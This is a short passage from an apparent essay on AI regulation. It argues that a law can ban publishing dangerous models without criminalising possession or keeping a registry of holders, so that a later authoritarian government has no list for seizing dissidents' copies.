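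If a government stopped obeying judges and holding fair elections, none of these clauses would restrain it. Its opponents would depend on what it couldn't easily take away, such as models already on their own machines or hosts in other countries. A law can ban publishing a dangerous model without making possession a crime or requiring a register of who has a copy. Such a law would let some criminals keep their models, but a later government would have no list to help it find and seize dissidents' copies. DNA screening and repairs to hospital software don't require such a list either.
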